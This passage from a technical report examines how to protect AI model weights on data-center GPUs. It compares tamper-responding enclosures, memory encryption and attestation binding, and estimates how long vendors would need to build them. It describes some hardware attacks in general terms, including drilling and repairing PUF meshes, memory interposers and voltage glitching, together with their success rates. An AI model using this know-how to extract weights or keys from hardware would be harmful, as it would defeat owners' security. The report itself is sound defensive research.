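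Power is easier to bring in. A GPU die runs at less than one volt, so supplying 1,200 watts takes more than 1,200 amperes. If the voltage regulators are inside the enclosure, the power can enter at about 50 volts and only 24 amperes.

GPUs fail too often for an operator to ignore repairs. Meta's figures for training Llama 3 imply at least 0.09 faults per GPU per year, or about six a year in a rack of 72. Many of these faults clear after a restart. If one in four required a replacement, the rack would lose about eight GPUs over five years. An operator could install spares in advance and never open the rack, but would need about 11% more GPUs. Petrie and Aarne note that spares work better in a rack where every GPU connects through central switches than in a grid like Google's TPUs, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbors.

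Storage and shipping are a smaller problem. The enclosure's sensors have to run from the factory onward, so a false alarm can happen during shipping. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019) reports that makers of battery-backed HSMs typically ship them by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. Götte and Scheuermann estimate that a low-power monitoring circuit would use about 1.7 ampere-hours a year, close to the capacity of one small camera battery. A few such batteries could protect a stored module for several years, although they would age faster beside a hot GPU.

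### What a false alarm costs

If a company has 100,000 sealed modules with one GPU each, and each module raises a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, the company will average 100 false alarms a year. The cost of each one depends on what the alarm erases or destroys.

| Response to the alarm | Recovery | Yearly cost of 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the session keys and loaded weights | Restart, attest again and reload the model | About $3,600 |
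| Erase the identity key too | Take the module out of service and enroll a new key | About $100,000, plus labor and shipping |
| Permanently disable the chip | Buy another GPU | $3 million |

These figures are based on the assumptions that a GPU costs $30,000 to buy and $3 an hour to rent, that reloading takes ten minutes and stops a group of 72 GPUs, and that enrolling a new key takes one GPU out of service for two weeks.

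Even $3 million is only 0.1% of what the GPUs cost, but the average is misleading if many alarms happen at once. A cooling failure in a room with 5,000 modules could overheat all of them, and if heat alone were enough to permanently disable them, the company would lose $150 million. Someone sabotaging the data center could cause the same loss.

Protecting weights doesn't require destroying the chip. Petrie and Aarne recommend permanent disablement to stop the chip's owner from removing the enclosure and then using the chip in forbidden ways. To prevent theft, they say, the device should erase its data and keys and make the tampering known, so that nobody trusts the device again. It could send the owner a regular signal that all is well, and the owner would investigate if the signal stopped.

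A graded response like the one in IBM's card is probably best. The enclosure would erase only the session keys and the weights if it detected an unusual temperature, but would also erase the identity key if the mesh were broken. The identity key would have to be in erasable memory, since an H100 can't erase the copy in its fuses.

Showing that a module has such a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of testing. If a test produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the modules' total running time, at the usual 95% confidence. A manufacturer would therefore have to run 3,000 modules for a year without a false alarm to support a claim of one false alarm per module every 1,000 years.

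### Keys made from the cover

Immler and colleagues designed a battery-free cover made from a flexible circuit board with a fine mesh of electrodes, folded over the electronics. A circuit underneath measures the capacitance between the electrodes, which is how much charge they hold at a given voltage. Tiny manufacturing differences make these values unique to each cover.

1. At the factory, the circuit measures the cover and calculates a key from the values. The device uses the key to encrypt its secrets, then discards the key and keeps only some data for correcting small measurement errors.
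2. Each time the device starts, the circuit measures the cover again and recalculates the key.
3. If someone has drilled through the cover in the meantime, the values have changed, the key comes out wrong and the secrets stay encrypted.
4. While the device is running, the circuit keeps checking the mesh and raises an alarm if it changes.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a component that derives a secret from its own manufacturing variations. Most PUFs are inside a chip and do not protect the board around it.

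The team made 115 covers for a device measuring 140 by 140 millimeters. The key depends on 128 measurements. A 0.3-millimeter hole always changed at least 23 of them, which destroyed about 80 bits of the key. On one cover, a hole changed 47.

Attackers can repair some of the damage from drilling. After the team drilled a 0.3-millimeter hole and reconnected the broken traces, only eight measurements were still wrong. Guessing those eight would mean searching about 28 bits, or some 200 million combinations, which a computer could do quickly if the attacker had somehow obtained all the other measurements. With a 5-millimeter hole, wide enough for an electromagnetic probe, 18 measurements were still wrong after repairs, leaving 62 bits to guess. The researchers had made this attack easier by doing half the repairs from the inside before fitting the cover. A separate check of the total capacitance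 detected both repaired holes.

The key worked from −20 °C to +60 °C in tests on three covers. Temperature changes typically caused errors in fewer than three to five measurements, and the repaired hole left errors in eight. The device has to correct the temperature errors and still reject a cover with a repaired hole, so the margin between a false alarm and a missed attack is small. A cover close to a GPU would also get hotter than 60 °C.

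Immler and colleagues aimed for security comparable to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2 and did not design the unit to be serviced, even by its owner. For an accelerator, the cover would be most useful in storage and shipping, when the module holds an identity key but no weights. While a model is running, the accelerator also needs fast sensors. Petrie and Aarne note that recalculating a key from a PUF may take seconds, whereas an alarm should take milliseconds.

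### A moving mesh

Götte and Scheuermann's inertial HSM solves the heat problem for air cooling by spinning a coarse mesh around stationary electronics. The mesh only has to pass over every point once per turn, so it can have long gaps that let air through to an ordinary cooler. An attacker has to tamper with the mesh while it moves or stop it first, and an accelerometer on the mesh detects any braking.

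At 1,000 turns a minute, a point 10 centimeters from the axis experiences about 100 times the force of gravity. No person could withstand that, so an attacker would need a robot that turns with the mesh. To keep a tool within a 5-millimeter window for ten seconds, the robot would have to match the mesh's speed to within about 0.05 turns a minute. The high speed also prevents false alarms. Even the strongest ground acceleration recorded in Japan's 2011 earthquake, about 3 times gravity, would be far too small to register as braking.

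The researchers built a prototype with space for a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card. The mesh was made of ordinary circuit boards, and a lamp powered it through solar cells. The mesh spun at more than 1,000 turns a minute, but the researchers had to clamp the prototype to the bench because it vibrated. The accelerometer's readings closely matched the calculated values. The researchers tested the mechanism and the sensor but did not try to break in, so their claim that an attack would be infeasible rests on analysis.

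The mesh hardly moves near the shaft, which makes the shaft the weak point, and a GPU's cables and coolant pipes would have to enter there. A mesh turning around the long axis of a server 45 centimeters wide and 9 high would also sweep out a cylinder 46 centimeters across, so each server would take up five times its normal height. The motor has to keep running during shipping, and at the 10 watts Götte and Scheuermann allow for it, a 48-hour delivery would need five to ten large laptop batteries.

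Unlike a conventional HSM, their design allows repairs. The operator gives a trusted technician a digitally signed token that lets them stop one particular machine during a set period. Afterwards, the machine uses its cryptographic identity to show that the repair went as planned. This works if the operator is honest, but if a government controls the operator, someone else must issue the token, preferably the model's owner.

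### Radio waves inside the case

A metal case reflects radio waves in a pattern that depends on everything inside it. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) put two antennas in a case, measured how well signals between 2 and 9 gigahertz passed from one to the other, and stored the result as a reference. An object pushed into the case changes the pattern. Fans and temperature changes also affect it, so the system first measures the pattern during normal use and then excludes the 30% of frequencies that vary most.

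In an empty metal box, the system detected needles 0.1 millimeters thick once they were 16 millimeters inside. The researchers then tested a running server for ten days while varying the load on its processors. A robot pushed a 1-millimeter needle 40 millimeters deep at 117 positions. With the threshold set so that normal operation never caused an alarm, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of those positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

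These rates are too favorable because Staat and colleagues left out about 50 other positions that the antennas covered poorly. The method is also weak near the walls of the case and probably below the main board. The researchers tested only metal needles and acknowledge that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect.

The test was also far too short to establish a false-alarm rate. Ten days without a false alarm on one server are consistent with a true rate of up to about 110 a year. At four readings a second, a module would take 126 million readings a year. A rate of one false alarm in 1,000 years would allow only one false positive in 126 billion readings, unless the module required several suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm.

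Of the three research designs, radio sensing is still the most practical for a GPU server. It can cover a large and irregular space, it does not interfere with cooling, and the operator can record a new reference after a repair. As in an HSM, the sensors need battery power whenever the server is off. A later paper, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), adds a panel that can change how it reflects radio waves.

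### Proposals for AI chips

Much of the work on enclosures for AI chips comes from research on enforcing rules about AI development. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would let a developer prove to a regulator or a treaty partner how it has used its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. Tampering would erase the secrets on both, including the key that signs the developer's claims. Optionally, tampering could also blow a large number of microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

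Petrie and Aarne discuss how to build a tamper-responding enclosure but do not settle on one design. Their rough guess is that developers would accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. For a $30,000 GPU, 2% is $600 and 20% is $6,000. HSM cards can cost more than either, so a module-sized enclosure would have to be much cheaper than existing products or have strong political backing.

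They also think nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they cannot estimate the cost per device. As of April 2025, they counted four devices with the top FIPS rating, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. Neither company publishes much about its protection, so outside researchers can't easily check it.

The review *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. Another review, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), said that nobody had extensively tested existing methods on the high-performance chips used to train AI.

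A working FlexHEG prototype measures a chip's power consumption, but it is not an enclosure. Work on enclosures continues, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites a 2026 proposal by Happel for tamper-proof enclosures around accelerators. There appears to be no published test of a tamper-responding enclosure around a running data-center GPU.

### Where to put the boundary

A larger enclosure protects more of the path that the weights take, but someone has to open it more often.

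| Boundary | What stays outside | GPU faults a year | Main cost | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module with one GPU | The host CPU and its memory; encrypted links | 0.09 | A new design for each accelerator | Nobody; the operator replaces it |
| Server with eight GPUs | Encrypted links to other servers | 0.7 | New chassis and cooling; eight GPUs stop at each opening | An authorized technician, after the server erases its keys |
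| Rack with 72 GPUs | Network, power and coolant connections | 6 | Sensors over a large area; 72 GPUs stop at each opening | The same, for the whole rack |
| Room with 5,000 GPUs | Outside connections only, but people inside can reach every machine | About 450 | Construction and guards | The operator's staff, while the machines run |

The fault rates are minimum estimates from Meta's figures, and they exclude failures of fans, memory modules and other parts. If the enclosure is a room, the rates indicate how often a GPU might need attention, but attending to it may not require opening the walls.

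A boundary around only the module leaves the CPU's memory exposed, which is the weakness TEE.fail exploited. If the boundary surrounds the whole server, an attacker can't reach the memory bus to install an interposer without setting off the sensors. Staat and colleagues describe a simple version that Amazon already uses for its cloud key-management HSM, in which a switch under the chassis cover erases the keys.

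Enclosing the whole rack also keeps the NVLink wires, which carry up to 260 terabytes per second in a Rubin rack, inside the boundary. But a mesh that size is hard to monitor. Götte and Scheuermann calculate that short-circuiting a 5-millimeter square in a mesh 10 centimeters across changes its resistance by 0.25%. A rack 60 centimeters wide, 120 deep and 220 high has a surface of about 9.4 square meters, and if one continuous mesh covered it, the same attack would change the resistance by less than 0.0003%. To match the sensitivity of the smaller mesh, the manufacturer would need more than 900 separately monitored sections.

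The server therefore looks like the best boundary against a hostile operator, preferably with added protection around the GPU package. It contains the CPU's memory, its failure takes relatively few GPUs offline, and the operator can swap it as a unit. However, the operator or a technician could still fit a device such as an interposer during a genuine repair and then seal it in. To prevent this, the model's owner would have to control when the server accepts a new reference state, and have someone it trusts inspect the inside first.

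### Seals and inspection

Tamper-evident seals are much cheaper than tamper-responding enclosures, because they need no battery or erasure circuit and a false alarm destroys nothing. Nuclear inspectors use seals with random features that are hard to copy, such as scratches in metal or the cut ends of optical fibers. They record the pattern when they fit the seal and check the seal against that record when they return. Data centers could combine such seals with cameras, which most already have.

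Petrie and Aarne argue that seals would be enough to check whether a developer has kept an agreement. Some older seals can be beaten, but a cheating developer would have to tamper with many chips without leaving a trace on any of them. That argument is much weaker for protecting weights, since a thief may need only one server.

Inspection helps when it happens before the GPU receives any secrets. An owner can check the seals after delivery or a technician's visit, and release the key to the weights only if the seals are intact. An inspector who finds a broken seal on a stored GPU can also have that GPU's identity revoked before anyone uses it to obtain a model. But once a model is running, an attacker who reads the weights right after a monthly inspection has four weeks to use them before anyone checks the seals again.

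A stronger box would not delay an attacker long enough. Götte and Scheuermann cite a 1973 lecture by David Boak of the NSA, who said that even the best safes withstand only several minutes of forced attack by an expert. In a seized data center, the attacker doesn't care about leaving marks, so a device can protect its secrets only by erasing them during the attack.

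## Changes to the chip, its memory and its attestation

An enclosure has to destroy the secrets inside it before an intruder can read them, and an H100 may hold 80 gigabytes of plaintext weights. If the GPU encrypted its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the enclosure would only have to erase a 32-byte key to make the memory's contents useless. An attacker who got a probe onto the memory wires without setting off an alarm would record only ciphertext.

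Today's data-center GPUs most likely don't encrypt their HBM. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights by scrambling their layout in GPU memory, claims that encrypting HBM would add prohibitive overhead to every access. That may be true of the methods CPUs have used, but a GPU running a language model uses its memory much more simply than a CPU does.

### Encryption, tags and counters

Encryption protects against someone who can only read the memory. Most research designs use counter mode, in which the chip computes

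C = P ⊕ E(address, counter)

where P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext and E is AES encryption under a secret key. The counter goes up with every write, so the same data gives a different ciphertext each time, and the table method behind TEE.fail no longer works. The chip can compute E(address, counter), called the pad, while it waits for the data, so decryption adds very little delay. But it must never use the same pad for two different writes. If it did, an attacker could combine the two ciphertexts, the pad would cancel out, and the result would be the difference between the two plaintexts.

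Encryption alone doesn't reveal tampering. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. The chip can detect this change with an integrity tag, which it calculates from the ciphertext, the address, the counter and a secret key.

The chip can also stop replay by keeping the current counters on the die, or by keeping them in memory protected by a tree of further counters, as Intel's first SGX did.

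### The hardware for 22 terabytes a second

An AES unit that processes 16 bytes per clock cycle at 1.5 gigahertz handles 24 gigabytes a second. GPU memory is much faster (VentureBeat gives the bandwidths for Blackwell and Rubin), so the chip needs many AES units working in parallel. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) also takes this approach.

| GPU | Memory bandwidth | AES units needed |
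|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | About 140 |
| Blackwell | About 8 TB/s | About 330 |
| Rubin | About 22 TB/s | About 920 |

These units would take up little space. If each one needs roughly 600,000 transistors, 140 of them would use about 0.1% of the H100's 80 billion.

The power overhead is larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate, to an order of magnitude, that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take about 11% of its power, or 77 watts. They assume in effect that each AES operation uses as much energy as an operation in the GPU's matrix units. Dedicated AES circuits would probably use less.

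Petrie and Aarne also suggest that the GPU's own programs could decrypt data after reading it and encrypt it before writing it back. This would work on existing chips if someone found a safe way to deliver the keys, but it would probably be far too slow. Their figures imply that the encryption would need 225 trillion operations a second. The matrix units can't run AES, and the H100's general-purpose units can do only about 67 trillion. Encrypting HBM at full speed therefore requires new chips.

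Tags take up memory and bandwidth. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes adds 12.5% to the memory needed, which is 24 gigabytes on a GPU with 192. It adds the same percentage to memory traffic, so a model limited by memory speed would generate text about 11% more slowly. One tag for every 512 bytes adds only 1.6%, but the chip then has to read all 512 bytes before it can check any of them, and GPUs often need as few as 32.

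A counter tree can add even more overhead, because each 64-byte block of memory needs a counter and 192 gigabytes contain 3 billion such blocks.

| Branches at each node | Levels | Space for the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | About 27 GB |
| 64 | 6 | About 3 GB |

A read may have to fetch a node from each level of the tree, unless that node is already cached on the chip. Wider nodes make the tree shorter but leave less room for each counter. With 64 counters in a 64-byte node, each counter gets about 7 bits and overflows after 128 writes. The chip then has to re-encrypt all the blocks that share the node.

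### Why weights need so little of this

A replay attack needs an older version of the data that the GPU would still accept. The GPU writes a model's weights to memory once, when the model loads, and then only reads them. If it also picks a new key for each session, there is no older version of the weights that it would accept.

*MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) uses this property to eliminate the tree. Its accelerator doesn't store counters in memory, because it can derive them from the computation it is running.

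1. All the weights share one version number, which goes up when the owner loads another model.
2. The version number for intermediate results combines the number of the current input with the number of the layer that produced them.
3. When the accelerator reads data back, it recalculates the version number and uses it to decrypt the data and check the tag.

Two small registers on the die are enough to hold the state. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the input, the accelerator can process 2⁵⁶ inputs before it needs a new key. The scheme also works for training, because each training step updates all the weights the same number of times.

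Hua and colleagues wrote about image and recurrent networks. Language models add the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has already processed. The cache grows with every token. The GPU normally writes each entry once and reads it many times, but the serving software later reuses the space for other customers' requests. One version number for each 2-megabyte page would probably be enough if the number changed every time the page was reused. A GPU with 192 gigabytes has 96,000 such pages, and their version numbers would take less than a megabyte on the die.

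Na, Lee and colleagues found in *Common Counters* (2021) that even in GPU programs with less regular memory use, most data is either written once or updated evenly, so large regions have the same counter value. Their design keeps a few common counter values on the die and uses ordinary counters for everything else.

### What the designs cost in tests

*TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) has software on the CPU keep a version number for each tensor (a block of numbers that the model handles as a unit). *Plutus* (Abdullah, Zhou and Awad, 2023) reduces the traffic from tags by using an encryption mode in which any change to a 16-byte block scrambles the whole block. If the decrypted values match ones the GPU has handled recently, tampering is very unlikely and the GPU can skip the tag. This may help less with model weights, which look much more random than the data in ordinary GPU programs.

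*SILK* (2026) stores the checks in the lowest bits of the weights, so the accelerator doesn't have to fetch separate tags. *SILK* adjusts other weights to compensate for the small errors this causes. The accelerator can start computing before a check has finished, but it holds back the output until the check succeeds.

| Design | Reported result | Compared with | Simulated or built |
|---|---|---|---|
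| MgX | Under 1% slower; a conventional tree cost 20% to 30% | No protection | Simulated |
| Common Counters | 2.9% slower; the best earlier method cost 11.5% | No protection | Simulated |
| TNPU | 7.5% to 10% faster | A design with a tree | Simulated |
| Plutus | 17% more throughput | PSSM, an earlier protected GPU | Simulated |
| SILK | 0.41% slower; separate tags cost 1.95% | No protection | Not established |

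The TNPU and Plutus figures measure improvements over other protected designs, not how much slower a protected chip is than an unprotected one. Hua and colleagues simulated an accelerator with 1,024 arithmetic blocks, a tiny fraction of what an H100 has. SILK's result is for a model with half a billion weights and a memory that delivers 4 bytes per cycle. At 1.5 gigahertz, that is less than a thousandth of a B200's bandwidth.

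The best evidence that the encryption itself is practical is NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 card, which already encrypts its memory traffic. The card has about a fifth of a B200's bandwidth, and it is unclear whether it also checks integrity or freshness. Together with the simulations, this suggests that CloakLM's "prohibitive overhead" is accurate for a full counter tree but too pessimistic for encrypting read-only weights.

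One recent simulation found a much higher overhead. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 51 TEE designs for accelerators and simulated nine language models on a chip whose memory encryption used different block sizes from the CPU's. Reconciling the block sizes added 40% to 45% overhead during text generation. This applies to systems that constantly pass protected data between the CPU and the accelerator. A data-center GPU keeps the weights in its own memory and can re-encrypt them once as they arrive, so it should avoid most of that overhead.

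### What memory encryption stops, and what stays in plaintext

Encryption with a fresh key for each session would defeat someone who reads the HBM wires or recovers the memory's contents after a restart. Tags would stop an attacker from using altered data, including bits flipped by Rowhammer. Yuan and colleagues (2021), who designed PSSM, cited Rowhammer as a reason to protect even stacked memory. Version numbers would prevent replay.

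The memory addresses would still be visible. A conventional language model reads the same weights in the same order for every token, so the addresses would reveal the model's structure but not its weights. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so the addresses would also reveal which ones it used.

The compute units need plaintext because multiplying two AES ciphertexts gives a result unrelated to the product of the original numbers. The GPU therefore has to decrypt the weights where they enter the die, and they travel through its caches, internal wiring and registers as plaintext. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on ciphertext, but Chrapek and colleagues report that it can be 10,000 times slower and takes minutes to run small image-recognition networks.

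The H100's main cache holds 50 megabytes, less than a thousandth of its memory, so only a small part of the model is on the die at any moment. But all the weights pass through the die every few dozen milliseconds, so optical probing, circuit editing and electromagnetic recording could in principle still reach them. BarraCUDA, the attack that recovered weights from a Jetson Nano, measured the GPU's calculations, so encrypting the memory would not have stopped it. Hua and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model and argue that recovering weights this way is much harder than recovering a short key.

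### Host memory

Encrypting the GPU's memory doesn't help if the attacker can read the weights or their key in the CPU's memory. Chuang and colleagues identify deterministic encryption as a fundamental problem for CPU memory and call for more research on methods that can protect a large memory without it.

The CPU could stop a passive interposer by storing a counter with each block and including it in the encryption. It wouldn't need a tree, because an attacker who only listens can't restore old data. According to Hua and colleagues, the 56-bit counters in the original SGX use 11% of storage and bandwidth. An active interposer such as Battering RAM could still put back an old block with its old counter, so stopping that attack also requires tags and a tree.

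Fully protecting only the most valuable data would add less overhead. Lee, Kim and colleagues use a counter tree for a small region that holds code and security data, and simpler protection for the rest. A server CPU could do the same for the keys in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) and for Intel's attestation enclave. The original SGX protected 128 megabytes this way, which is far more than those keys need. The weights would still pass through the deterministically encrypted region, but the table method doesn't work on them.

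Either change needs a new CPU. Intel and AMD would have to make it, and NVIDIA could make it in its own Vera CPUs.

### Leaving the CPU out

If the GPU didn't have to trust the CPU, an attacker with an interposer on the host's memory would have nothing to steal. In Hua and colleagues' design, the owner of the weights opens an encrypted channel directly to the accelerator, checks its attestation report, and sends the weights through the host, which passes on only ciphertext.

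This is less common than relying on the CPU. Of the 51 designs that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 42 depend on a TEE in the CPU and nine can work without one. Those nine include one for Graphcore's accelerators and one for Huawei's Ascend 910A, both of which researchers tried on real chips.

The main difficulty is that the host still controls what the accelerator runs. A hostile operator could send the accelerator a program that copies the weights into host memory, so the accelerator would have to reject any program the owner hadn't signed. Wang and colleagues propose that the owner sign the whole sequence of commands, because the host could omit or reorder commands that were signed separately.

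Fast confidential servers already send their work as recorded graphs of commands, which an owner could sign once and the GPU could check before the first run. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each command the CPU sends to a B200. In their test program, generating one token took 181 commands and was 2.4 times slower in confidential mode. When they recorded all 181 as a single graph that the GPU could replay, the slowdown fell to 4%.

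The CPU also turns text into tokens, schedules requests and divides the GPU's memory among users. Someone would have to move this work to a trusted processor on the accelerator or show that a hostile host couldn't misuse it. NVIDIA could deliver some of these changes in firmware, but a processor able to do all of it would probably require new silicon.

### Tying the GPU to its CPU and its session

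As long as a GPU depends on a CVM, its attestation report should identify the CVM the GPU is connected to. An exchange that binds the report to that CVM could work as follows.

1. The owner sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The CVM creates a key pair for this session. The CPU signs a report that covers the random number, the software in the CVM and the new public key.
3. The GPU opens a session with the CVM. It signs a report that covers the same random number, the CVM's public key and the public values from their Diffie–Hellman exchange.
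4. The owner checks that both reports contain the same public key, and that this CPU and this GPU were installed together.
5. The owner releases the key to the weights, encrypted for that public key.

A GPU in another computer would fail the fourth step because its report would contain a different public key. An attestation key stolen from another Intel CPU would fail too, but only because that CPU isn't on the owner's list.

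The exchange doesn't stop someone who uses an interposer to extract the listed CPU's key, so host memory needs better protection too. The exchange would also require a company with 100,000 GPUs to register about six new pairs a day, assuming the fault rate Meta reported for its H100s and one replacement for every four faults.

The GPU's firmware assembles its attestation report, so NVIDIA could probably add the new fields through an update. Other companies would have more work to do. Of the 44 accelerators in the designs Wang and colleagues surveyed, 34 had no attestation at all, and only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had deployed the complete attestation process.

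Wang and colleagues also object to combined attestation. For Intel TDX and the H100, Intel's verification service currently passes on the GPU's evidence, so it may learn the GPU's identity and the customer's security policy. They recommend separating the CPU and GPU checks or hiding these details cryptographically. TEE.fail exploited separate checks that had no link between them, but the owner can avoid both problems by verifying the two reports itself.

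### Hardening the root of trust

All of this relies on a key and a security processor inside the GPU. Smartcards already use the defenses below, and the H100 may have some of them too.

A glitch detector sends a signal through a chain of logic gates and checks that it arrives on time. If the voltage drops, the signal is late, and the detector resets the security processor before it can act on a wrong result. On a GPU, the voltage also dips when thousands of compute units start work together, so a sensitive detector could trigger a reset when there is no attack. Giving the security processor its own voltage regulator on the die would reduce this noise. It would also prevent attackers from glitching the processor through an external regulator, as Buhren and colleagues did with AMD's CPUs. The detector could still miss a laser that disturbs a few transistors far from it.

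With duplicated checks, a single fault is not enough. The boot code verifies the signature, waits a random time and verifies it again. In the attack on AMD's Zen 3, a fault worked in 0.13% of attempts, at about 1,100 attempts an hour.

| Independent checks to defeat | Chance per attempt | Average time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | Under an hour |
| 2 | 0.00017% | 22 days |
| 3 | 0.00000022% | 47 years |

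With a hundred chips working in parallel, the attack would take about six months instead of 47 years. The checks also may not be independent, since an attacker can try the settings that worked on one check on the next. Repeated checks work best with a limit on failed starts. NVIDIA can add the repeated checks to later firmware through an update, but the first boot code is in read-only memory, so changing it requires a new chip.

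A physically unclonable function (PUF) inside the chip could replace the fused identity key. It could derive the key from memory cells on the die, each of which tends to settle at the same value, 0 or 1, whenever it powers on. The fuses wouldn't contain the key, so an attacker couldn't recover it by photographing them. Wang and colleagues list an FPGA design that gets its permanent key this way. The key still exists in the circuits while the chip is using it, so a PUF doesn't stop fault injection, power analysis or a laser aimed at the cells during startup.

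**Shields on the back.** A thin, opaque metal layer on the back of a GPU's die would block a laser and still conduct heat. A thick cover wouldn't work because the GPU's heat leaves through the back. An attacker could polish away a passive layer, so the chip would also need sensors that detect its removal and stop the chip from starting. Chipmakers have begun to put power wiring on the back of some new processors to improve performance, and this wiring should also obstruct optical probing. None of these measures blocks electromagnetic recording from outside the package.

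It is safer to assume that someone will eventually extract a key from one chip, and to limit what an attacker can do with that key. The manufacturer can avoid putting the same secrets in every chip, like the ones in the Tegra X2's boot code.

An owner that already accepts only registered GPUs could also permanently assign each one a part of the model. A trillion-weight model needs at least thirteen H100s, so one stolen key would then open at most about a thirteenth of it. A counter in each attestation report could also reveal a copied identity, because the real GPU and the imitation would eventually report the same number. Both measures need careful records, and the counter detects the theft only afterwards.

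According to Wang and colleagues, AMD plans to build Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, into future GPUs. Outsiders can look for mistakes in an open design, but openness alone doesn't make the chip harder to probe or glitch.

### The changes side by side

The costs below are estimates or simulated results unless a product already has the feature.

| Change | Attack it stops | Cost | What it needs |
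|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt HBM with a new key for each session | Reading the memory wires; recovering memory after a restart | Up to about 11% of power | New GPU silicon |
| Integrity tags for HBM | Altered memory, including Rowhammer | 1.6% to 12.5% of memory and bandwidth | New GPU silicon |
| Version numbers kept on the die | Replay of old GPU memory | About 1% to 3% slower, including encryption and tags | New GPU silicon and driver changes |
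| Stored counters in host memory encryption | Passive interposers such as TEE.fail | About 11% of storage and bandwidth, less for a small region | New CPU silicon |
| GPU that doesn't trust the CPU | All theft of weights and keys from host memory | Rewritten serving software; signed programs | Firmware, and probably new GPU silicon |
| Bound reports and a list of pairs | Borrowed GPUs; keys stolen from unlisted CPUs | Registration after every replacement | Firmware and the owner's software |
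| Glitch detectors | Most voltage faults | Some false resets | New GPU silicon |
| Separate regulator for the security processor | Faults through the main power supply | A little space | New GPU silicon, or a new board if the regulator is outside the die |
| Duplicated checks | Single faults | A slightly slower start | Firmware; new silicon for the first boot code |
| Identity key from a PUF | Imaging the fuses | Error correction and registration at the factory | New GPU silicon |
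| Shield with sensors on the back of the die | Optical probing and circuit editing from behind | Harder cooling and manufacture | New GPU silicon and package |
| Keys limited to registered GPUs and parts of a model | Use of one stolen key against a whole fleet | Record-keeping; less freedom to move models | The owner's software |

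## How long a tamper-resistant accelerator would take

Most of the changes to the chip need new silicon, which takes years to design, make and test. No vendor appears to have published a schedule for a tamper-resistant accelerator, so the best way to estimate one is to add up the time each engineering step would take. This gives an estimate of months for new firmware and procedures, two to four years for a tamper-responding enclosure around existing chips, and about three to six and a half years for a new chip.

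### How quickly vendors have added protection before

The H100's confidential mode grew out of a feature for playing films. NVIDIA's GPUs already had a protected memory region for decoded video. The hardware stopped any circuit that read from that region from writing anywhere else, except for the display circuit, which could send the picture to the screen. NVIDIA's engineers realized that new firmware could use the same protection for customers' data on Ampere, the generation before Hopper. They built a proof of concept, and Microsoft let some Azure customers try it. The proof of concept kept data secret but not code, and it couldn't prevent changes to either.

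Closing those gaps required new hardware in the H100. NVIDIA says its engineers asked for the features late in the chip's development and the hardware teams still managed to include them. The software took more than a year longer. The H100 went on sale in late 2022, but early access to the software began in July 2023 and the general release came in February 2024, according to the version history in the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur.

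This is encouraging for small additions that build on existing circuits, but it is weak evidence about an encryption engine that has to handle every memory read and write, or a sensor that changes how the factory assembles the package. A vendor would have to plan for either from the start.

Encrypted links between GPUs arrived with Blackwell, one generation after Hopper, the first confidential GPU. NVIDIA announced Hopper in March 2022 and Blackwell in March 2024, so a feature that just misses one generation may have to wait about two years for the next. Encrypting the PCIe link in hardware has taken longer because the CPU, the GPU, the firmware, the driver and any switch between the two chips must all be compatible, which requires support from several companies. In August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur still described hardware PCIe encryption as a future option for Blackwell, and measurements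 published in 2026 showed that the encryption was done in software.

IBM has released new security cards at a similar pace, alongside its mainframes in 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2022. The 4770 got its Level 4 certificate almost 15 months after the first mainframe containing it shipped. IBM had been making such cards since the 1990s, so a company building its first enclosure for a GPU would probably need longer.

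### The steps and their lengths

| Step | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture definition | 6 to 12 months | Estimated |
| Chip design and verification | 12 to 21 months | Estimated |
| Manufacture and packaging of the first chips | 4 to 6 months | Estimated |
| Major chip change, from design to rollout | About 3 years | Estimated, from unnamed sources cited by Petrie and Aarne |
| Firmware, from early access to general release | 7 months | Documented for the H100 |
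| Board, rack and enclosure design | 9 to 15 months | Estimated |
| FIPS 140-3 validation | About 29 months | Documented for the H100, at Level 2 |
| Independent attack testing | 6 to 12 months per round | Estimated |
| Replacement of older accelerators | 2.7 to 3.9 years | Estimated by Epoch AI from past growth |

The manufacturing estimate is based on the number of layers in a chip. A wafer of 5-nanometer-class chips goes through roughly 80 rounds of patterning at a day to a day and a half each, which takes about three to four months in total. Mounting the memory stacks, closing the package and testing the result add another one or two months.

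The figure for FIPS validation covers the period from February 2024, when the H100 was already under test, to about late July 2026, the date of its certificate. Some of that time was probably spent waiting in NIST's queue, which a vendor can't shorten. Level 4 would require more testing than the H100's Level 2. But validation delays deployment only for customers who need the certificate, such as US federal agencies.

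### Firmware and procedures

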